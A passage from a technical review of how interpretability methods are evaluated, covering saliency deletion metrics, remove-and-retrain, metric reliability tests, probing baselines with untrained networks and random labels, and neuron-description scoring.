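| 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The score is the area under this curve. Each step is a quarter of the image wide, and its height is the average of the probabilities at its two ends, so map A scores

¼ × (0.65 + 0.25 + 0.075 + 0.05) ≈ 0.26,

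and map B scores about 0.67. A low area is good, because it means that covering the supposedly important patches quickly destroyed the prediction.

An insertion curve starts from an empty image and adds the patches, most important first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Map A's order gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90, and an area of 0.67. These probabilities are map B's deletion values in reverse order, because adding the beak first produces the same image as covering everything else.

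The filler used to cover a patch affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the network, so they started their insertion curves from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant color, because a good network can often infer what a small blurred patch contained. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Good is your Explanation?* that a metric may also favor attribution methods that use the metric's filler as their baseline. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline might do better when the metric paints the removed pixels black.

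### Images unlike the training data

Graying out many pixels in a photograph produces an image unlike the ordinary photographs the network was trained on. The network's output may fall for that reason, even if the grayed-out pixels were unimportant.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the photographs still contained most of the information a network needs.

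They built their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), on this observation. For each attribution method, they computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels that the map ranked most important, and trained five new networks from scratch on the modified images. The better the method, the lower the accuracy of the new networks should be. They compared 18 methods and variants on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. As controls, they also used a random choice of pixels and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network.

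The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than the random choice on every dataset and at every level of removal. They did no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad's averaged maps also did worse than the random choice. Only SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, beat the random choice by a wide margin. Without retraining, the three basic methods had seemed to work, because removing the pixels they ranked highest quickly lowered accuracy.

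Retraining solves one problem and creates another, because the new network is not the one that the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and their own test on artificial data shows why it matters. Each example has 16 features,

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

and the label says whether z is positive. Only four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features carry information about the label. The noise η affects all 16, and ε adds a little separate noise. The researchers deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

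They treat the first result as an error, but a least-squares model does use those 12 features. Its weights are roughly proportional to

a − [(a·d)/(d·d)]d,

which is generally nonzero for all 16, because the extra features allow the model to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. Deleting them really does break the model. Retraining shows which features contain information about the label, whereas a faithful explanation should show which ones the original model uses.

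A map's benchmark score can also improve for reasons unrelated to the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps without using the model or the data. This can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the scores. They trace the improvement to a bias toward blurry maps, which also appears in a variant of the benchmark called ROAD. Hooker and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect when they squared the values of a map. Squaring only discards the signs, but it moved the three basic methods from below the random control to slightly above it. The squared ranking may be fairer, since it puts strongly negative pixels near the top, but the improvement still came from changing how the pixels were ranked, without adding information to the map.

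### Reliability measures from psychological testing

Without correct saliency maps for comparison, researchers can't directly check whether a metric is valid (measures what it should), but they can check whether it is reliable (gives consistent results). *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) borrowed ways of checking reliability from psychological testing, treating each saliency method as a test given to the network and each image as a rater who administers it.

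They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and computed maps for all 10,000 test images. The four methods were sensitivity (the size of the gradient), gradient × input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes importance back from the output layer by layer. An edge detector served as a control. One metric was the average drop in the network's output over L deletion steps,

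(1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)],

where f is the output for the predicted class and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k pixels have gone. They computed it with the most important pixels removed first, when a large drop is good, and with the least important removed first, when a small drop is good. The other metric removed single pixels and correlated each pixel's importance with the drop it caused. For both metrics they tried two fillers, the average color and random colors.

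Which method ranked highest depended on these details. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient × input did best with the average color as the replacement, and SHAP did best with random colors. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient × input did worst. The edge detector doesn't use the network, so its maps can't be faithful to it. It did well because it gives low importance to large areas of even color, such as sky, and painting over these with another plain color removes little information that the network uses.

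To see whether the images agreed on which method was best, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of the metrics was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose steady position near the bottom had made the rankings look more consistent. A method's average grade therefore says little about which method will explain the next image best.

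Metrics that were supposed to measure the same thing also disagreed. Across images, the single-pixel metric's correlation with most-important-first deletion ranged from 0.00 (for SHAP) to 0.34 (for sensitivity). Correlations between the two deletion orders ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, but agreement would have made them negative, because a large drop is good in one order and bad in the other. They were probably positive because some images lose their class easily whichever pixels are removed. If so, the score measures how fragile the prediction is as well as how good the map is.

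Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and one dataset, and present their results as a warning that such metrics can be unreliable. They didn't measure test-retest reliability, a standard check, because the attribution methods they tested always gave the same map for the same image. Many versions of SHAP can give different results for the same input because they rely on random samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same model and input and found that the top-ranked features changed substantially. A common measure of distance between explanations understated these changes.

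### How MetaQuantus grades a metric

A metric could get a perfect reliability score, an alpha of 1, just by always returning the same ranking. MetaQuantus, the grading procedure of Hedström and colleagues, therefore uses both minor perturbations and disruptive ones, which change the predicted class.

The first part of the grade compares the scores themselves:

IAC = (1/K) Σₖ d(q, q′ₖ).

Here q is the list of scores for N images, q′ₖ is the list after the k-th of K random perturbations, and d is the p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the scores have shifted in one direction. A high p-value means no clear shift, which is desirable after a minor perturbation but not after a disruptive one, so the disruptive test uses 1 − IAC.

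The second part compares rankings of L attribution methods:

IEC = (1/(N·L)) Σᵢ Σⱼ Uᵢⱼ.

After a minor perturbation, Uᵢⱼ is 1 if method j keeps its place in the ranking for image i, and 0 otherwise. After a disruptive perturbation, it is 1 if the method's score gets worse. The overall grade is the average of the four numbers. The table gives the mean grade over perturbations of the image and of the weights, for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

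| Metric | What it measures | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | Area under a deletion curve | 0.698 |
| Parameter randomization | Similarity of maps before and after the weights become random | 0.697 |
| Sparseness | How far a few pixels hold most of the importance | 0.636 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Largest change in the map, relative to a small change in the image | 0.615 |
| Max-sensitivity | Largest change in the map after a small change in the image | 0.610 |
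| Random logit | Similarity of the maps for two classes | 0.604 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Share of the importance inside the object's outline | 0.580 |
| Complexity | How evenly the importance is spread | 0.562 |
| Pointing game | Whether the most important pixel is inside the outline | 0.537 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Correlation between the importance of random groups of pixels and the drop when they are removed | 0.480 |

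The standard deviations range from 0.03 to 0.10, so adjacent metrics in this ranking are often too close to separate. The two faithfulness metrics are at opposite ends of the ranking. With three attribution methods, a random ranking would keep each method in its place a third of the time after a minor perturbation. Faithfulness correlation did no better than chance, at 34% when the image changed and 33% when the weights did.

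The pointing game had the opposite problem. Its score got worse in only about 3% of cases after the weights were disrupted. Hedström and colleagues suggest that the most important pixel falls inside a large outline whatever the map looks like. Consistent with this, metrics of this type responded more on a dataset with smaller outlines.

To check the procedure, they also graded two deliberately useless metrics, one that always returned the same scores and one that returned random scores. Each failed at least one part of the test, as it should. But the constant metric got 1 on both minor parts and 0 on both disruptive parts, for an overall grade of 0.5. That was higher than the grade for faithfulness correlation, so the four separate results are more informative than their average.

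Many metrics also can't reach a grade of 1. If a metric involves random sampling, its scores vary a little even when nothing has changed, and the p-values then spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5, so this part of the grade can't get much higher than that, however stable the metric is. Most of the ImageNet values are close to 0.5.

A deeper difficulty is that the disruptive half of the test changes the network or the image and then computes a new explanation, which may be just as faithful as the old one. Fel and colleagues note that faithfulness can be high even for a random predictor. If the new explanation is faithful, a good metric should give it a high score, but MetaQuantus would count that as a failure. Pixel-flipping has the reverse problem, because its strong response to the disruption might have little to do with the map. The disruption usually lowers the probability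 of the original class, which changes the area under the deletion curve even if the order of the pixels stays the same.

### Rebuilding a model's predictions from an explanation

A more direct test damages only the explanation, leaving the model and the data unchanged. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) did this for their own new metric in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it.

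Suppose a model predicts house prices from size and age. According to the explanation, a size of 120 square meters adds $40,000 to the average price of $200,000, and an age of 30 years subtracts $10,000. The rebuilt prediction is $230,000, which the researcher compares with the model's own. In general, the explanation gives a curve cⱼ for each feature, and the rebuilt predictor adds up the values of the curves:

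g(x) = α₀ + c₁(x₁) + … + cₚ(xₚ).

The constant α₀ only sets the average. Nothing else is fitted, because a flexible predictor could learn things that the explanation doesn't contain. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²,

where f is the model, f̄ is its average output, and the sums run over data that the explanation method never saw. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

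Selbæk and Hammer scored four methods. Partial dependence plots (PDP) show the average prediction when one feature is set to a given value. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the effects of small changes in a feature. SHAP and LIME explain single predictions, LIME by fitting a simple linear model around each input. To get a curve from each of these two methods, the researchers sorted the inputs into 20 bins by feature value and averaged the importance values in each bin.

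They then replaced the explanations with two nulls. The permuted null shuffles the values of each curve, so a 60-square-meter house might get the effect of a 120-square-meter one. This keeps every effect the same size and removes only the link between feature values and effects. The randomized null replaces the curve with noise of the same amplitude. These are the average scores over 13 real tabular datasets and four types of model.

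| Method | Intact | Permuted | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | −0.380 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | −0.693 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | −0.617 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | −0.196 |

A negative score means that the rebuilt predictions are worse than always guessing the model's average output. If the damaged predictions have variance V_g and no correlation with the model's outputs, which have variance V_f, the two variances add up in the error, and

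R² ≈ 1 − (V_f + V_g)/V_f = −V_g/V_f.

The size of the negative number therefore depends on the size of the curves. LIME's null scores are closest to zero because its fitting procedure shrinks its curves, and flat curves would score exactly zero. For this reason, Selbæk and Hammer report the intact score separately from the size of the fall.

This design tests the metric directly because only the explanation changes. The model, the data and the predictions to be matched stay the same, and the damaged explanation is worse by construction, so if the score had stayed high, only the metric could have been at fault. The researchers describe one tempting version of the metric that would have failed this test. SHAP values for an input always add up to the model's output minus its average output. A predictor that estimates new outputs by averaging these totals over nearby inputs is therefore averaging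 the model's own outputs, and shuffling the SHAP values among the features of each input would not change the score.

To test how much of a high score depends on the explanation, the researchers also applied the binning step directly to the model's own predictions. They had to fit a weight for each curve in this control, because the curves overlap and would otherwise count the same effect several times. The control scored 0.781. With fitted weights, SHAP scored 0.823, ALE 0.806 and PDP 0.805, so these three explanations added only 0.024 to 0.042. LIME scored 0.762, below the control.

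A correct explanation can have a low intact score. If a model computes x₁x₂ from two independent features that average zero, the correct partial dependence curves are both flat and score 0, since neither feature has any effect on average. Selbæk and Hammer proved that when the features are independent, adding up the PDP curves gives the best possible approximation of this additive form, so any remaining error comes from interactions between features. As the proof implies, SHAP did slightly worse than PDP on artificial data with independent features. It did better only on the real data, where features depend on each other.

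### Six metrics on damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer used the same idea to compare their metric with five established ones. They added more and more noise to each explanation, measured in multiples of the curve's amplitude, and finally permuted it. They then calculated the fraction of comparisons in which each metric preferred the intact version, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Metric | Noise of half the amplitude | Noise of twice the amplitude | Permuted |
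|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Rebuilt predictions | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Infidelity makes small random changes to the input and compares the change in output with the one the explanation implies. It usually detected noise but gave the permuted explanation a better score than the intact one about two-thirds of the time. According to the researchers, this is because the score depends largely on the size of the importance values, which permutation preserves. At every level of damage, sparseness and complexity rated the damaged version better more often than the intact one, because noise tends to concentrate importance in a few features by inflating their values. Neither is meant to measure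 faithfulness, so this is a problem only for readers who take a good score as a sign of a correct explanation.

Faithfulness correlation ranked first in this test but last under MetaQuantus, while sparseness ranked near the bottom in this test but third under MetaQuantus. Some of the difference may come from the data, since one study used photographs and the other used tables with far fewer features. The tests also have different criteria: MetaQuantus requires a metric to rank methods consistently even when their maps may be about equally good, whereas this test only requires it to tell an explanation from a damaged copy. A noisy metric can therefore do well on this test and still do badly under MetaQuantus.

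The comparison may somewhat favor the researchers' own metric, since it is computed from the curves they damaged. Even so, they found no statistically significant difference between it and faithfulness correlation. Max-sensitivity measures only how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and never compares the explanation with the model's output. It did well because noisy and shuffled curves are jagged and so change a lot, which has little to do with faithfulness. A completely flat explanation would get the best possible score, but none of the damaged versions was flat.

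## Probing accuracy on untrained networks and random labels

A probe's accuracy can come from something other than what the network learned. The probe may recognize the input words, or it may memorize a label for each word during its own training. Researchers measure how much the input words explain by probing an untrained network with the real labels. They then probe the trained network with random labels for the words to measure how much the probe can memorize.

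### How researchers train and interpret a probe

To train a probe, a researcher freezes the network's weights, runs sentences through it and records the activations. The probe learns to predict the labels from these activations, and the researcher tests it on new sentences. The simplest probe is linear and computes

softmax(Ah + b),

where h is the list of activations, A and b are numbers that the probe learns, and softmax turns the results into a probability for each label. A multilayer probe has one or more hidden layers between the activations and the labels, so it can learn more complicated rules.

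In *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues built ten probing tasks for encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a list of numbers. In one task, the probe must classify the main verb as past or present tense. If it succeeds, they wrote, the encoder "is storing readable tense information".

High probing accuracy alone can't show what information a network relies on for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, describe a growing body of work that uses probes to identify this information.

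### Real labels on an untrained network

Conneau and colleagues included untrained encoders in their comparison. These encoders had random weights, but their input was fastText vectors, which are lists of numbers learned earlier for each word from large amounts of text. The table shows the results for a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the sentence word by word in both directions while updating a running summary. The trained version had learned to translate English into French. The table also includes a probe on the plain average of the fastText vectors, with no encoder.

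| Task | Guessing | Average of word vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0% | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0% | 82.1% | 85.8% | 90.3% |
| Singular or plural object | 50.0% | 79.8% | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| Sequence of main phrases | 5.0% | 68.1% | 71.8% | 81.9% |
| Whether a random word replaced the original | 50.0% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.2% |

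Training the network to translate raised probing accuracy on tense by 0.3 points. The probe couldn't memorize the main verbs, because no verb form was the main verb in both the training and the test sentences. But in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the sentence's verbs, so the probe could usually infer the answer from the other verbs.

The replaced-word task is harder to explain. The average of the word vectors did little better than guessing, so the words alone aren't enough, yet the untrained encoder did as well as the trained one. Conneau and colleagues suspect that the LSTM's architecture helps, but they couldn't identify how. Anyone who compared the trained encoder only with guessing would have wrongly attributed its 23-point advantage to the translation training.

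The untrained baseline also needs the same architecture as the trained encoder. With a convolutional encoder, the tense probe scored 78.2% before the encoder was trained and 87.9% after, a much larger gain than with the LSTM. *No Training Required* (2019) tested several kinds of random encoder on the same tasks and found them very competitive with trained encoders on tasks that mostly depend on picking up certain words, including tense and number.

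Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, looked for the reason by varying how much labeled data the probe received. They probed LSTMs for parts of speech and for supertags, 1,327 detailed labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbors. With all the labeled data, the untrained network was only 3 points behind the best language model on parts of speech and 8 behind on supertags. With 1% of the data, it fell below every trained network and even below a simple rule that gives each word its most frequent label. With the same cut, the best language model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

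They suspected that a probe trained on enough examples can memorize which labels go with which combinations of neighboring words. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from the activations at a given position. Probes on the untrained network did better than those on any trained one. The data from Conneau and colleagues fit this explanation. Their probes identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained with 88.8% accuracy on the untrained LSTM and 58.3% after translation training. An untrained network is therefore a demanding baseline for any property that a probe can work out from the words.

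### Random labels on a trained network

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives each word in the vocabulary one random label and uses it every time the word appears. If "cat" is labeled "adverb", it keeps that label in every sentence. A probe can therefore do well on new sentences, but only by recognizing each word and recalling its label. This makes a harder null to beat than shuffling the labels across all the words in the data, because nothing a probe memorizes from shuffled labels helps it with new sentences.

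For parts of speech, they drew the random labels from the same 45 tags as the real ones, with roughly the same frequencies. They then trained the same kind of probe on each set of labels and subtracted the accuracy on random labels from the accuracy on real labels to get the selectivity.

The table shows the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
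|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the large multilayer probe can learn the random labels nearly as well, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, a popular way to limit what a network can learn by randomly switching off units during training, didn't help with this probe, but shrinking the hidden layer or using fewer training sentences did.

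Hewitt and Liang also probed for grammatical links, where the probe must find the word that a given word depends on. In the random version, each vocabulary word is randomly assigned to always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one large hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. A simpler probe had a higher selectivity, 6.6, but a lower accuracy on the real links, 89.0%.

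They then combined the two nulls by also measuring selectivity on an untrained network, which had random LSTM weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. These are the results for the linear probe on parts of speech. The random-label accuracies are calculated from the other two columns.

| Activations | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
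| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained network, which might suggest that the layer learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang argue that its higher selectivity suggests it did. They reason that words are harder to recognize from its activations, so a probe that still labels them correctly must be using other information. This is plausible, but almost all of the difference in selectivity comes from the random labels. Selectivity can rise because a layer has lost information about the words, even if it has gained none about grammar.

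The random-label column also conflicts with the idea that only the probe itself can learn a control task, because the same linear probe scored anywhere from 65.2% to 75.7% depending on the activations it received. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a language model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same study had shown it to be the most selective. The study concluded that the activations can also contribute to the score on random labels.

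Control tasks are still used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, presents selectivity as evidence that a network "genuinely encodes the target property", but the score cannot show that. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trained probes with random activations and with random labels on Llama, Gemma and Qwen language models.

Researchers can also design the labels to test for a specific shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce a correct answer when researchers copy it into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe might learn only where in the reasoning a state comes from. One control gives all states at a position the same random label,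 which a probe can learn only by recognizing the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only the position still helps predict the label. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### The reply from information theory

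Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be simple. They see probing as a way to estimate mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where T is the label and R the activations. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The probe's average prediction loss can't be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error, so every probe gives a lower limit on the information in the activations. The best probe gives the most accurate limit. Choosing a weaker probe because it is more selective only makes the estimate worse.

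Two different sentences almost never produce the same activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from the activations. The activations must then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same holds for an untrained network, because random weights also produce different activations for different sentences. Mutual information therefore can't show what a network learned. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the network. They recommend that researchers work out how to measure how easily information can be extracted instead.

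They also object to control tasks. Memorizing words is part of knowing a language, they argue, so a good probe shouldn't have to be bad at it. Control tasks also remove ambiguity. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. A lookup table that remembers each word's label, and guesses the most common label for new words, has an accuracy of

1 − uv,

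where u is the share of test words that never appeared in training and v is the share of these for which the guess is wrong. If 5% of the words are new and the guess is wrong for 80% of them, the table scores 96% without any knowledge of grammar. The objection is stronger against choosing the probe with the highest selectivity than against reporting the random-label score. That score is useful because it shows what memorization alone can achieve.

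In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose a baseline that removes the context. It replaces the activations for each word with a fixed vector c(R) that is the same in every sentence. The information gained from context is

G = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

They measured this gain for a multilingual version of the language model BERT in eleven languages, with fastText vectors as the baseline. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The fastText vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT reduced it to 0.23, so BERT's gain over the baseline was 0.16 bits. BERT did better than the baseline in only five of the eleven languages. For the type of grammatical link between two words, BERT did better in every language, but its largest gain, in English, was 12% of the original uncertainty.

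In Turkish, the measured gain for parts of speech was −0.13 bits. In theory, the gain can't be negative, because BERT's activations contain all the information in the fixed vectors. The probe couldn't extract all of it from a limited number of examples, so results in practice depend on how easily a probe can extract the information, which mutual information doesn't measure.

### Measuring how much effort a probe needs

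Voita and Titov (2020) quantify this effort in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% uncompressed, and both train the same probe on those labels. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. Alice and Bob then retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels.

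A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 bits for 0.99. The total length of the message is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i batches gives to the correct labels of the next batch. A probe that has to see every word before it can label it makes expensive mistakes in the early batches, even if its final accuracy is high. The message length thus builds in the comparison that Zhang and Bowman made with small and large training sets.

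Voita and Titov used a large multilayer probe to apply the method to parts of speech in ELMo and to Hewitt and Liang's control task. ELMo's layer 0 contains only context-free word vectors.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

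At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels need a much longer message. Of ten versions of the probe at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten had shorter messages for the real labels. A second way of calculating message length, which includes the probe itself in the message, gave similar results. This method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real labels, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

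The method also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In other experiments, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. For parts of speech, a probe on layer 1 was 97.8% accurate with the trained network and 95.7% with the random one, while the message lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. For labeling phrases, the lengths were 570 and 1,081 kilobits. But the random network's message for parts of speech was still about 38 times shorter than it would be without a probe, so message lengths need a baseline for comparison as much as accuracies do.

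### Properties that the network never needed

A property may be irrelevant to a network's task even if training made it easier to read. Ravichander and colleagues tested this with natural language inference, a task in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a large dataset, they selected 69,652 pairs of sentences in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the answer. They trained one network on these pairs and another on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense. They did the same with singular subjects and singular objects. The table shows the probes' accuracy for networks that average the states of an LSTM.

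| Property | Network trained on ordinary pairs | Network trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93% | 82.79% |
| Subject number | 79.53% | 78.81% |
| Object number | 76.11% | 75.48% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the probes detected all three properties well, and almost equally well whether or not the property could have been useful. The automatic sorting by tense matched the probing benchmark's labels about 89% of the time, so some verbs in other tenses probably got through, but they seem unlikely to have produced nearly the same score as ordinary data.

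Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that Ravichander and colleagues started with. When they used random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4% in networks trained on the full dataset. Even with random vectors, the network trained only on past-tense pairs scored about the same as the one trained on ordinary pairs, and both scored above 50%.

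Ravichander and colleagues also used an artificial task, which let them control the data. They trained a network to classify whether two strings of the letters a and b started with the same letter, and inserted the letter c at a random position in a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but probes detected it far more accurately than chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may keep details because nothing in its training removes them.

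For this reason, Ravichander and colleagues say that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. If researchers suppress a property in the activations and the network still does its task just as well, the network didn't need the property. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, and Ravichander and colleagues don't accept it as proof that the property matters.

### Three experiments with a hundred nulls each

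*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares each trained network with 100 randomized versions to allow for variation between random networks. It calculates a p-value from how many of the randomized versions do at least as well as the trained one, and reports three experiments with linear probes.

The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences from IMDb movie reviews. For each layer of BERT, the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probes were far more accurate than chance at every layer, but at no layer was their accuracy statistically distinguishable from that of probes trained on the randomized networks.

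A little algebra shows how a random network can do so well. Suppose each word w has a random vector e_w. The average for a sentence of n words is (1/n) Σ e_w, and a linear probe with weights β computes

β · (1/n) Σ e_w = (1/n) Σ (β · e_w).

The probe therefore gives each word its own score, β · e_w, and averages the scores. Training β can give "awful" a negative score and "wonderful" a positive one, even if the vectors carry no meaning, as long as they differ from word to word. Random layers mix the vectors but preserve enough of these differences for a probe to use.

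The input words already carry much of the information about sentiment, and the comparison with the null measures only what training added. A small difference therefore doesn't show that BERT lacks this information. It could mean that BERT adds little to what a probe can learn from the words, or that 1,000 sentences are too few to detect the addition. The difference was larger in the later layers, but still not significant. A better test of what BERT adds would use sentences whose sentiment can't be read from the separate words, such as "I expected to hate it".

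In the part-of-speech experiment, the probes labeled individual words in 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, the only layers that beat the null. Their advantage over the null was much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always gives the most common label. The paper warns that, as with sentiment, this doesn't mean the other layers lack the information.

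The third experiment repeated work by Gurnee and Tegmark on whether language models represent geography. The researchers gave place names to Pythia-160m, a small language model, and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. This time they kept the trained word vectors in the null and randomized only the layers above them. Probes on the word vectors alone reached an R² of about 0.45, so they could predict nearly half of the variation in the coordinates before the model had combined any words. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained model's final layers scored higher than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations of the null scores.

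A difference of 25 standard deviations is reliable but not necessarily large, because the random networks all scored about the same. A trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the random layers' 0.38, but a probe would still read the coordinates less well from it than from the model's original word vectors, which scored 0.45. The paper's conclusion that the model learns to encode space beyond what its word vectors contain therefore requires the final layers to exceed both scores.

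## Scores for neuron descriptions when concept labels are removed or added

An automatic description method describes what activates a single unit in a network. The description's score depends on the concept vector, the labels that mark where the described concept is present. Deleting half of these labels at random, or adding an equal number of false ones, makes the labels fit the unit less well, so the score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on 18 metrics, and only five passed.

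### How a description becomes a list of numbers

Suppose a method proposes the description "pets" for a neuron in an image network. The neuron's activations on the images in a dataset form the activation vector a. The concept vector c has a 1 for every image that shows a pet and a 0 for every other image. If raters disagree about an image, its entry can be the share who saw a pet. The description's score is a function s(a, c).

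Oikarinen and colleagues call this scheme NeuronEval and used it to write the evaluations from 19 studies in the same form. The evaluations differ in the metric, the dataset, the source of the concept labels, and what gets labeled (whole images, pixels, or tokens, which are words or parts of words). In many studies, for example, raters see the images that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the description fits them. In NeuronEval, this measures the neuron's recall, the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept. It doesn't test whether other images with the concept also activate the neuron.

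Many of the metrics need yes-or-no activations, so researchers count the neuron as active on a fixed share of inputs, such as the 5% with the highest activations. Each input is then a true positive (TP) if the neuron is active and the concept is present, a false positive (FP) if only the concept is present, a false negative (FN) if only the neuron is active, or a true negative (TN) if the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent.

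| Metric | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN), the share of active inputs that contain the concept |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP), the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all inputs |
| AUC | Chance that a random active input has a higher concept label than a random inactive one, with ties counting half |
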